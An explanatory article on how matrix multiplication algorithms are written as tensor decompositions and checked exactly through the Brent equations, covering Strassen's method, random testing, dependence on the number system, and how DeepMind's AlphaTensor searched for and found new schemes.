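# Checking AI-generated algorithms without trusting the AI: the tensor decomposition test and how far it extends to proofs and code

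## How is a matrix multiplication algorithm written as a tensor decomposition?

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and matrix multiplication combines two such tables into a third. Neural networks and scientific computing use the operation heavily, so even a small saving in steps is worthwhile. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to do it. An algorithm produced by a neural network might be wrong in some case that nobody has tried. But anyone can check a matrix multiplication algorithm completely by writing it as a short list of numbers and comparing that list, using exact arithmetic, with a fixed table that defines matrix multiplication. If they match, the algorithm is correct for every possible input, no matter who or what produced it. Whether AI-written proofs and programs can be checked in a similar way depends on what makes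 this case so easy.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two 2×2 matrices A and B, and write a₁₂ for the entry in row 1, column 2 of A. Each entry of the product C = AB comes from one row of A and one column of B. Multiply the matching entries and add:

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

That makes two multiplications for each of four entries, eight in all, plus four additions. For n×n matrices the same rule takes n³ multiplications.

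In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. His method first forms seven products, each of them a combination of entries of A times a combination of entries of B. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3 × 3 Matrices*, writes them as follows:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
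- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Four sums then give the entries of C:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

The second sum, m₃ + m₅, is the quickest to verify. It expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as the ordinary rule requires. As a numerical example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, and the four sums give C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), the same result as the ordinary method.

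When the matrix entries are single numbers, Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of the ordinary method's four. It is worthwhile only for large matrices.

### The operation as a table of 64 numbers

Matrix multiplication is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each of its two inputs separately. If B is fixed, doubling every entry of A doubles every entry of C, and replacing A with A + A′ gives AB + A′B. The same holds for B when A is fixed. Each entry of C must therefore be a sum of terms, each a fixed number times an entry of A times an entry of B, with no constants, squares or products of two entries of A. These fixed numbers describe the operation completely.

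With four entries in each of A, B and C, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such numbers. Arranged in a cube, they form the *matrix multiplication tensor* (a tensor, for present purposes, is a three-dimensional table of numbers, as a matrix is a two-dimensional one). The number at position (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁) is 1, because the product a₁₂b₂₁ goes into c₁₁. The number at (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₂₂) is 0, because that product does not go into c₂₂. The eight products in the ordinary method account for eight ones:

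- for c₁₁: (a₁₁, b₁₁, c₁₁) and (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁)
- for c₁₂: (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₂)
- for c₂₁: (a₂₁, b₁₁, c₂₁) and (a₂₂, b₂₁, c₂₁)
- for c₂₂: (a₂₁, b₁₂, c₂₂) and (a₂₂, b₂₂, c₂₂)

The other 56 entries are 0. The tensor is the same for all matrices of a given size, as Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, the AlphaTensor paper. For n×n matrices it has n⁶ entries, of which n³ are ones, so the 4×4 case has 4,096 entries and 64 ones.

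### Strassen's method as a sum of simple tensors

The *outer product* of three lists of four numbers, u, v and w, is the 4×4×4 tensor whose entry at position (i, j, k) is the product of the i-th number of u, the j-th number of v and the k-th number of w. A nonzero tensor of this kind is a *rank-one tensor*. The 12 numbers in the lists determine all 64 of its entries.

Each of Strassen's seven products corresponds to one rank-one tensor, described by three lists of coefficients. The list u holds the coefficients of a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂ in the left factor, v holds those of b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁ and b₂₂ in the right factor, and w holds the product's coefficients in c₁₁, c₁₂, c₂₁ and c₂₂. For example, the second product, m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁, is added in c₂₁ and subtracted in c₂₂, so its triple is u = (0, 0, 1, 1), v = (1, 0, 0, 0), w = (0, 0, 1, −1).

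The outer product of these three lists has four nonzero entries. The 1 at (a₂₁, b₁₁, c₂₁) is one of the eight ones in the target. The target has zeros at the other three positions, so other products must cancel those entries. The tensor for m₄ has a −1 that cancels the 1 at (a₂₂, b₁₁, c₂₁), the tensor for m₆ has a 1 that cancels the −1 at (a₂₁, b₁₁, c₂₂), and the tensor for m₁ has a 1 that cancels the −1 at (a₂₂, b₁₁, c₂₂). All the other unwanted entries in the scheme cancel in the same way, and the seven tensors add up to exactly the target.

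| Product | u (entries of A) | v (entries of B) | w (entries of C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| m₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| m₃ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| m₄ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| m₅ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| m₆ | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
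| m₇ | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

A *decomposition*, or *scheme*, is a list of R rank-one tensors whose sum is the matrix multiplication tensor. The table above is a decomposition with R = 7. The ordinary method gives one with R = 8, in which each term has a single 1 in each of u, v and w.

The translation also runs the other way, from any decomposition to an algorithm. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, derive it in a few lines. Number the entries of each matrix from 1 to 4, and write T(i, j, k) for the entries of the tensor. By definition, cₖ is the sum of T(i, j, k)aᵢbⱼ over all i and j. Replace T by the sum of its R rank-one terms and regroup:

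cₖ = Σᵣ wᵣ(k) · (Σᵢ uᵣ(i)aᵢ) · (Σⱼ vᵣ(j)bⱼ)

The two brackets do not involve k, so the product in each term is computed once and reused for every output. The algorithm therefore uses R multiplications in total. Multiplications by the fixed coefficients in u, v and w do not count towards R, because the coefficients are part of the algorithm, not its input.

Catalogues differ in how they order the entries of w. Most, including Perminov's files, list them for the transpose of C, with rows and columns swapped, because this makes the roles of the three lists symmetric. The AlphaTensor paper uses the order in the table above. A program that assumes the wrong order will reject a correct scheme.

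The *rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. The tensor for multiplying 2×2 matrices has rank 7. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) credits 1971 work by Winograd and by Hopcroft and Kerr with proving that six terms are not enough. For 3×3 matrices, the rank over ordinary numbers is unknown. The best known scheme has 23 terms, and Perminov puts the rank somewhere from 21 to 23. He counts at least 78,634 essentially different 23-term schemes, whereas every seven-term scheme for 2×2 matrices is Strassen's under some change of coordinates.

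The tensor format excludes some algorithms, such as those that divide or that multiply two entries of A together. For large matrices this exclusion does not matter, because Strassen showed in 1973 that any algebraic algorithm for matrix multiplication yields tensor decompositions whose number of operations grows at the same rate.

### From small matrices to large ones

Strassen's identities hold even when the entries are themselves matrices, because checking them never requires swapping two factors. Every product in a tensor decomposition has its A-part on the left and its B-part on the right, and the check compares coefficients of aᵢbⱼ in that order. Identities that do require swapping can fail for matrices. For example, (x − y)(x + y) = x² − y² relies on xy = yx, which is usually false for matrices.

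Strassen's method also works on 4×4 matrices if each matrix is cut into four 2×2 blocks and each block is treated as a single entry. The method needs seven products of blocks, and each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 where the ordinary method needs 64. Multiplying 8×8 matrices takes 7³ = 343 multiplications instead of 512. At size 1,024, after ten rounds of halving, the count is 7¹⁰, about 282 million, compared with 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion.

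Adding two 500×500 blocks takes 250,000 additions, while multiplying them in the ordinary way takes 125 million multiplications. This is why theorists count multiplications and mostly ignore other operations.

The same reasoning applies to any scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications. Applied recursively d times, the scheme multiplies matrices of size N = nᵈ with Rᵈ multiplications, which equals N^(logₙ R) because d = logₙ N. *Fast Feasible and Unfeasible Matrix Multiplication* (2018) proves that the total number of operations, including additions, is at most a constant times this power of N, for every N. Matrices whose size is not a power of n can be padded with zeros.

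With n = 2 and R = 7, the exponent is log₂ 7, about 2.807, compared with 3 for the ordinary method. The number of multiplications is meaningful only relative to the size of the matrix. The 23-term scheme for 3×3 matrices has exponent log₃ 23, about 2.854, which is worse than Strassen's. A 3×3 scheme would need at most 21 terms to have a lower exponent than Strassen's, since 22 terms give 2.814.

The formula gives an upper bound on the number of operations, and a different recursion can sometimes use fewer. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) starts from a 6×6 scheme by Moosbauer and Poole with exponent 2.8075, slightly higher than Strassen's 2.8073. Some of the scheme's recursive calls together form a 2×2 matrix product, which Strassen's method computes with one fewer multiplication. Applying this idea repeatedly lowers the exponent to 2.8019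 without changing R.

The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the limit on how low the exponent can go as n grows without bound. The blog post *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists record upper bounds of 2.376 in 1990, 2.371339 in 2024 and 2.371177 in August 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned that result into an explicit recursive algorithm of Strassen's type, built on a fixed identity for much larger blocks. In November, OpenAI proved that ω is also at least 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

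Small schemes are still useful. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are so large that it would be worth using only on matrices too big for anyone to ever multiply. This is why Fawzi and colleagues searched for small explicit decompositions.

### The vocabulary of checking

Finding a scheme and confirming it are separate jobs. The *searcher* is whatever produces a candidate, such as a neural network, a random walk, or a person working by hand. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the candidate, based on a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. A *certificate* is data that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to be reliable, including the checker, its compiler and runtime, and the hardware.

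Factoring is a small example of all five. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and offers 83 and 97 as the certificate. The specification calls for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The checker is anyone who can multiply, and the trusted base is that person's arithmetic or calculator. How the searcher found 83 and 97 doesn't affect whether the claim is true, but the wording of the specification matters. Without "greater than 1", the pair 1 and 8,051 would pass without showing that 8,051 is not prime.

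For Strassen's method, the claim is that seven multiplications are enough to multiply two 2×2 matrices. The certificate is the table of seven triples, which contains 84 small numbers, and the specification is the tensor with its eight ones. The checker adds up the seven outer products and compares the result with the tensor at all 64 positions. Each position gives one equation, and together these are called the Brent equations. Finding a decomposition with few terms is much harder than checking one. Fawzi and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no one knows an efficient method that always works, and that the search is also hard in practice.

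People who publish schemes now tend to expect readers to run the check themselves. Perminov's collection of 62,029 schemes for 3×3 matrices comes with a script that verifies them. When AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, produced a new matrix multiplication formula, a contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, a forum for users of proof-checking software, confirmed it with a short program. The program took only the formula from AlphaEvolve, expanded the algebra, and compared the result with the ordinary product.

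## How is a candidate decomposition checked, and what does passing prove?

A short program can settle whether a candidate scheme is correct. It tests the Brent equations, one for each position in the matrix multiplication tensor. At position (i, j, k), where i numbers the entries of A, j those of B and k those of C, the equation is

Σᵣ uᵣ(i) · vᵣ(j) · wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

The equations are named after Richard Brent, whose *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (1970) described an early computer search for new schemes. For n×n matrices there are n⁶ equations: 64 for 2×2 matrices, 729 for 3×3, 4,096 for 4×4 and 15,625 for 5×5. Subtracting the candidate's sum from the target leaves a tensor of the same size, called the *residual*. It is zero everywhere exactly when all the equations hold.

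Finding a 23-term scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices means solving 729 cubic equations in 621 unknown coefficients. Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019), in *New ways to multiply 3×3-matrices*, judged that a standard algebraic solver would need an absurd amount of time. Checking a scheme takes only arithmetic, because its coefficients are already known. Julian Laderman, who published the first 23-term scheme in 1976, wrote that he had solved the equations by hand and would explain how in a later paper. As far as Heule and colleagues could tell, he never wrote it. Readers could still confirm that his scheme was right by putting its coefficients into the equations.

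### The checker

The right-hand side of each equation comes from the definition of matrix multiplication. Suppose i stands for the entry of A in row p and column q, j for the entry of B in row s and column t, and k for the entry of C in row x and column y. Then T(i, j, k) is 1 if q = s, x = p and y = t, and 0 otherwise. The whole checker fits in a few lines:

```
check(u, v, w, n, R):
    for every i, j, k from 1 to n²:
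        total = 0
        for r from 1 to R:
            total = total + u[r][i] * v[r][j] * w[r][k]
        if total ≠ T(i, j, k):
            reject
    accept
```

The check must use exact arithmetic, because floating-point numbers carry rounding errors and a small residual does not prove that a decomposition is correct. Brent's search brought the sum of squared residuals for a 25-term 3×3 scheme down to 0.183, and it was still slowly falling when the run ended. That suggested a 25-term scheme existed but did not supply one. Perminov, who found more than half of the schemes in his collection by numerical approximation, converts each result to whole numbers or fractions and then checks it in exact arithmetic.

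When the loop runs on Strassen's scheme, for example, it checks that the pair a₁₁b₁₁ has coefficient 1 in c₁₁ and 0 in c₂₂. Only two of the seven products contain this pair. Product 1, (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), contributes +1 to both c₁₁ and c₂₂. Product 6, (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂), goes only into c₂₂ and contributes −1. The totals are 1 for c₁₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for c₂₂, as required. The same calculation confirms the other 62 equations.

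Suppose a searcher subtracts product 6 in c₂₂ instead of adding it. The total for a₁₁b₁₁ in c₂₂ becomes 1 + 1 = 2. Product 6 expands into four pairs, so four equations fail and the other 60 still hold.

| Position | Required | After the sign error |
|---|---|---|
| (a₁₁, b₁₁, c₂₂) | 0 | 2 |
| (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₂₂) | 0 | 2 |
| (a₂₁, b₁₁, c₂₂) | 0 | −2 |
| (a₂₁, b₁₂, c₂₂) | 1 | −1 |

When the faulty scheme multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), it gives c₂₂ = 65 − 35 − 2 − 22 = 6 instead of 50.

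### Why passing covers every input

A decomposition that passes the check gives the right product for every A and B, even though the checker never multiplies two actual matrices. When the scheme's k-th output is multiplied out, the coefficient of each aᵢbⱼ is the left-hand side of the Brent equation at (i, j, k). If every equation holds, these coefficients match those of the true product. Multiplying out requires only the distributive law and that the scheme's fixed coefficients commute with the matrix entries.

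Conversely, if the equation at (i, j, k) fails, the scheme gives a wrong output when A has a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere, and B has a 1 at position j and zeros elsewhere. The only nonzero term is then aᵢbⱼ = 1, so the scheme outputs the left-hand side of the failed equation as entry k, while the true product has T(i, j, k) there. In the faulty version of Strassen's scheme, setting a₁₁ = b₁₁ = 1 and everything else to 0 produces c₂₂ = 2 instead of 0.

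The checker is therefore sound and complete for this specification, meaning that it accepts a scheme if and only if the scheme is correct. In *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the same argument in both directions for 3×3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2. They also proved it in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in a formal language.

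### The number system is part of the specification

Every wrong total in the table above differs from the required one by 2. Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so those differences become 0 and the faulty scheme passes all 64 equations. The scheme is in fact correct modulo 2, because adding and subtracting are the same operation there and the sign error changes nothing. In the numerical example, 6 and 50 are both even, so both count as 0.

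Whether a decomposition is correct depends on the number system. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices is correct modulo 2, but satisfying the equations there does not prove that it works for ordinary numbers. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* (2022), a reply to the AlphaTensor paper, also gives a 47-multiplication scheme and restricts it in its first lines to rings of characteristic 2, meaning rings in which 1 + 1 = 0. A *ring* is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the usual laws, except that xy and yx may differ.

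If a scheme with integer coefficients passes the check over the integers, it works in every ring. Any ring contains a 1, and therefore 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and their negatives, so every integer has a counterpart there. Sums and products of integers carry over to sums and products of their counterparts, so a true equation between integers remains true in the ring. The counterparts also commute with everything in the ring, so they can move past matrix entries as the proof requires. One check over the integers therefore covers real and complex numbers, polynomials, arithmetic modulo any number, and matrices whose entries are themselves matrices. Sidebottom (2026), in *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, gives a single Lean theorem stating that a particular 23-product program returns AB for every pair of 3×3 matrices A and B over any ring. Lean rechecks the proof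 in under ten seconds.

Passing the check guarantees less when a scheme uses fractions. A coefficient of ½ makes sense only where 2 has an inverse, which rules out arithmetic modulo 2 and the fixed-width integers of ordinary computers, which work modulo a power of 2. Of Perminov's 62,029 schemes, 18,314 need fractions. Perminov also reports a recent proof that the rank for 3×3 matrices modulo 2 is exactly 23. This means no 22-term scheme with integer coefficients exists, because reducing it modulo 2 would give a scheme of at most 22 terms. The proof does not rule out a 22-term scheme that uses halves, because such a scheme has no version modulo 2.

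Searchers often work modulo 2, where each coefficient is a single bit, and then try to *lift* the result to ordinary numbers. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) describes the usual method, Hensel lifting. If a scheme passes modulo 2, every entry of its integer residual is even. The program adds either 0 or 2 to each coefficient to make the residual divisible by 4. Products of two such corrections are multiples of 4 and drop out, so the program can find the corrections by solving linear equations. The next round makes the residual divisible by 8, and so on. After a few rounds, the program looks for small integers or fractions that leave the right remainders. For example, a remainder of 3 modulo 4 may stand for −1. Perminov accepts the result only if it satisfies the Brent equations exactly.

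Lifting can fail, because the linear equations may have no solution. For multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) reports schemes with 74 and 75 terms modulo 2. None of these lifted, though some with 76 terms did. Other schemes lift only if fractions are allowed as coefficients. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports one for multiplying a 2×5 matrix by a 5×8 matrix. Its coefficients have denominators involving 3, 5 and 7, so it cannot be used modulo any of those primes.

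### From the table to a program

The Brent equations apply to the table of coefficients. To save additions, authors usually publish a program in which several products share intermediate sums, and the program may not match the table. Sun (2026), in *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, reconstructs the three coefficient lists from the printed program and compares them with the published table. The verifier then tests all 729 equations over the integers and repeats the tests modulo 2 and modulo 3. Passing over the integers already implies passing modulo 2 and 3, but Sun keeps the repeats because they can expose slips in the verifier, such as a wrong sign or swapped coordinates.

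Sidebottom expands the finished program algebraically, keeping the factors in order, and compares all nine outputs with AB. The first time this check was run, it caught an error in how signs were handled. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the search tools, the Lean proofs and much of the paper's text under Sidebottom's direction. Sidebottom rests the results on the checks "rather than on trust in either the author or the tools".

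### Cheap to check, hard to find

The checker computes one triple product for each term at each position, R·n⁶ in all. That comes to 448 products for Strassen's scheme, 16,767 for a 23-term 3×3 scheme and 192,512 for a 47-term 4×4 scheme. An ordinary computer finishes any of these checks in a fraction of a second.

Finding a scheme takes far more computation than checking one. A 47-term scheme for 4×4 matrices has 47 × 48 = 2,256 coefficients, so even if each can only be 0 or 1, there are 2²²⁵⁶ candidates, a number with 680 digits. Heule and colleagues used about 35 years of computing time to collect more than 13,000 new schemes for 3×3 matrices. Checking 13,000 of them takes about 218 million triple products, which a computer can do in seconds.

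Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that finding the rank of a tensor is NP-hard in general. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) summarises his argument, which starts from 3SAT. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Håstad showed how to turn any such list into a tensor and a number r so that the tensor has rank at most r exactly when all the conditions can be met. A fast method for finding ranks would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and so would solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

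How hard it is to determine a tensor's rank depends on the number system, although the same few lines of code check a candidate decomposition in all three cases below. Modulo a prime, there are finitely many candidates, so exhaustive search works in principle. Over the fractions, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always determine the rank, according to *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (Schaefer and Stefankovič, 2016). Over the integers, no algorithm can, as *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (2021) notes, citing work by Yaroslav Shitov.

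Håstad's theorem is about tensors in general and does not show that matrix multiplication tensors are among the hard ones. Some searches for matrix multiplication decompositions are quick. Palladinos (2026), in *SAT Certificates for the Matrix-Multiplication Challenges over F_2*, solved ten benchmark versions of the 23-term problem modulo 2 by flipping one coefficient at a time until the residual reached zero, and each successful search took less than a second. A quick check is not guaranteed for every tensor either. Schaefer and Stefankovič show that some decompositions over the real numbers require very complicated coefficients, and a certificate containing them could be too long to read. Published matrix multiplication schemes mostly use small integers and simple fractions.

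### Testing on random matrices instead

A more familiar way to test an algorithm is to run it on some inputs and compare the answers. Suppose we test a scheme in tensor form by drawing every entry of A and B independently at random from S, a finite set of numbers from a *field* (a number system where you can divide by anything except zero). A wrong scheme then passes a single test with probability at most 2/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

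Suppose the residual E is nonzero at (i, j, k). Up to sign, the error in cₖ is the sum of E(i′, j′, k)·aᵢ′bⱼ′ over all i′ and j′.

1. In this sum, aᵢ is multiplied by a combination of entries of B in which bⱼ has a nonzero coefficient. Once the other entries of B are fixed, at most one value of bⱼ makes that combination zero, so this happens with probability at most 1/|S|.
2. If the combination is not zero, then once the other entries of A are fixed, at most one value of aᵢ makes the whole error zero. Again the probability is at most 1/|S|.

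This is a special case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, by which a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/|S|. Here d is 2 because each term of the error is an entry of A times an entry of B.

The faulty version of Strassen's scheme has an error of 2(a₁₁ − a₂₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) in c₂₂, so it gives the right answer whenever a₁₁ = a₂₁ or b₁₁ = −b₁₂. With entries drawn from the 101 whole numbers from −50 to 50, that happens 1.97% of the time, just under the bound of 1.98%. The probability that ten independent tests all miss the error is below 1 in 10¹⁷. Modulo 2, the bound is 2/2 = 1, which is useless, but multiplying the chances of success in the two steps shows that a wrong scheme still fails at least a quarter of the time.

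These figures apply when the tester draws the matrices after the searcher has committed to a scheme. A searcher who knew the test matrices in advance could fit a wrong scheme to them. The exact check doesn't depend on secrecy, and it takes so little computation that random testing saves hardly any. Random tests are more useful when exact checking would take too long, as in Freivalds' method for checking a single product of two large matrices.

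Testing a scheme on a fixed set of inputs can also prove it correct. The inputs are all pairs of matrices in which A and B each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. There are n⁴ such pairs, 16 for 2×2 matrices and 256 for 4×4. By the argument above, their outputs contain the left-hand side of every Brent equation, so passing all these tests is equivalent to passing the exact check.

Neither kind of test gives the same assurance for an arbitrary program. A program could multiply matrices correctly except when a₁₁ is 7,919, and return zeros in that case. It would pass all 16 fixed tests and every random test in which a₁₁ was not 7,919. Forbidding "if" statements does not solve the problem. A program could compute the right product and then add to c₁₁ the product of (a₁₁ − s) over all s in S. This extra term is zero for every matrix with entries in S, so no test drawn from S can detect it, but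 the answer is wrong whenever a₁₁ is a real number outside S. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma still applies, but the error now has degree |S|, so the lemma's upper bound on the chance that a random test misses it is |S|/|S| = 1, which gives no assurance.

The bound of 2/|S| depends on knowing, before any test, that the error has degree at most 2. A scheme's format guarantees this, because a table of coefficients can only describe products of one combination of A's entries with one combination of B's. Running a program, by contrast, does not reveal the degree of its error. The checker reads the table as data and does the arithmetic itself, so it never has to run the searcher's code.

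## How did AlphaTensor search, and why need nobody trust it?

AlphaTensor treats the search for a scheme as a single-player game called TensorGame. The board is the residual, and the aim is to reduce it to zero in as few moves as possible. A neural network suggests the moves. Its suggestions may be poor, but the rules guarantee that any game that reaches zero produces a correct scheme.

### The rules of TensorGame

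At the start, the board holds the matrix multiplication tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, and subtracts their outer product from the board. The player wins when every entry is zero. The moves then form a decomposition, with one multiplication per move.

Fawzi and colleagues set a reward of −1 for each move, so shorter games score higher. For 2×2 matrices, the ordinary method scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7. If the tensor has not reached zero after 125 moves, the game stops and the player receives a further penalty. The program calculates this penalty by cutting the remaining tensor into matrices and adding up their ranks. That many extra terms would be enough to complete the decomposition, so a player gains nothing by letting the game reach the limit.

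Counting the nonzero entries on the board shows why the game is hard to play well:

| Moves played | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strassen's method | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | |

Strassen's first product clears two of the eight ones but puts −1 in six positions that were zero. After five moves the board has as many nonzero entries as at the start, and the last two moves clear them all. A player who judged progress by counting nonzero entries would choose the ordinary method and never find Strassen's.

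The player needs extra moves to correct a mistake. Suppose the player gets the sign of Strassen's sixth product wrong, as in the faulty scheme discussed earlier. After seven moves, four entries are still 2 or −2, so the game continues. One more move, with u = (−2, 0, 2, 0), v = (1, 1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 0, 0, 1), sets them to zero and gives a correct scheme with eight multiplications.

Every coefficient must come from a fixed set, which is {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} for ordinary arithmetic and {0, 1} for arithmetic modulo 2. Using whole numbers keeps the test for zero exact. But Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss good schemes that need other coefficients, such as fractions. A move for 4×4 matrices contains 48 coefficients, so with five values for each there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or about 3.6 × 10³³, compared with a few hundred at most in Go.

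### How the program chooses a move

AlphaTensor is based on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. Its neural network receives the current board, the last few moves and the number of moves played so far, and it outputs a *policy* and a *value*. The policy is a probability distribution over possible next moves. The value estimates the reward still to come, which is in effect an estimate of how many more moves the game needs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes the first step as taking in the matrix multiplication tensor and producing a rank-one tensor.

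The program cannot list 10³³ moves, so it draws a small sample from the policy, typically 32. It then compares them by looking ahead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Starting from the current board, the program follows a path through moves it has already considered. It favours moves that have a high estimated value, that the policy rates as likely, or that it has rarely tried.
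2. When it reaches a board it has not yet examined, the network proposes new moves and estimates the value of that board.
3. The program uses this estimate to update its opinion of every move on the path.

After 800 rounds, or 200 early in training, the program plays one of the moves it has visited most often. The order of subtractions does not affect the result, so many sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the program merges them to avoid repeating work. It also uses an optimistic value, averaging only the top quarter of the outcomes that the network predicts, because only the best game matters.

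### Training

Decomposing a tensor is hard, but adding up randomly chosen rank-one tensors is easy and gives a tensor with a known decomposition. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million training examples this way, each from at most 125 rank-one terms, and trained the network to recover the terms. These synthetic examples made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 steps. After that, 70% came from games the system had just played, 25% from the synthetic examples and 5% from its best games so far.

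The synthetic examples can teach the network answers that are longer than necessary, because a tensor built from 40 random terms may also have a decomposition with 35. *OpenTensor* (Sun and Li, 2024), an attempt to reproduce AlphaTensor, found redundant terms in more than 70% of the tensors generated by the original method. A network trained on them tends to overestimate rank.

AlphaTensor also plays on transformed versions of the target tensor. Replacing every u, v and w in a decomposition with Mu, Mv and Mw, where M is an invertible matrix, gives a decomposition of a different tensor with the same rank. If the player decomposes this new tensor, multiplying each list by M⁻¹ gives a scheme for the original one. Fawzi and colleagues generated 100,000 such *changes of basis*. A scheme that is hard to find in one version may be easier to find in another, and the player needs to succeed in only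 one.

They chose matrices with whole-number entries and determinant 1 or −1. The inverses of such matrices also have whole-number entries, so converting a scheme back never introduces fractions. But it can introduce coefficients outside the original set. The 49-term schemes for 4×4 matrices contain entries from −4 to 2.

A single network learned to handle every format up to 5×5 matrices, with smaller tensors padded with zeros. Training on all the formats together helped with the hardest cases. For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, a system trained only on that size got no lower than 49 terms, while one trained on all the formats reached 47.

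Training took about a week. It used 64 cores of Google's TPU chips to update the network, while 1,600 *actors*, programs running on other TPUs, played the games. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) notes that the AlphaTensor paper does not estimate how long the trained system then took to find the reported schemes.

### What it found in 2022

Fawzi and colleagues compared AlphaTensor's results with the best known schemes for 20 formats. AlphaTensor improved on five of them and matched the other 15. The table gives the number of multiplications for those five formats.

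| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaTensor, ordinary numbers | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×5 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The 47-term scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 received the most attention, because nobody had beaten the 49 multiplications needed when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their 47-term schemes to ordinary numbers by turning each 1 into either 1 or −1. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, proved that no choice of signs works for these schemes or for the 96-term schemes for 5×5 matrices. Some other 47-term scheme might still work for ordinary numbers.

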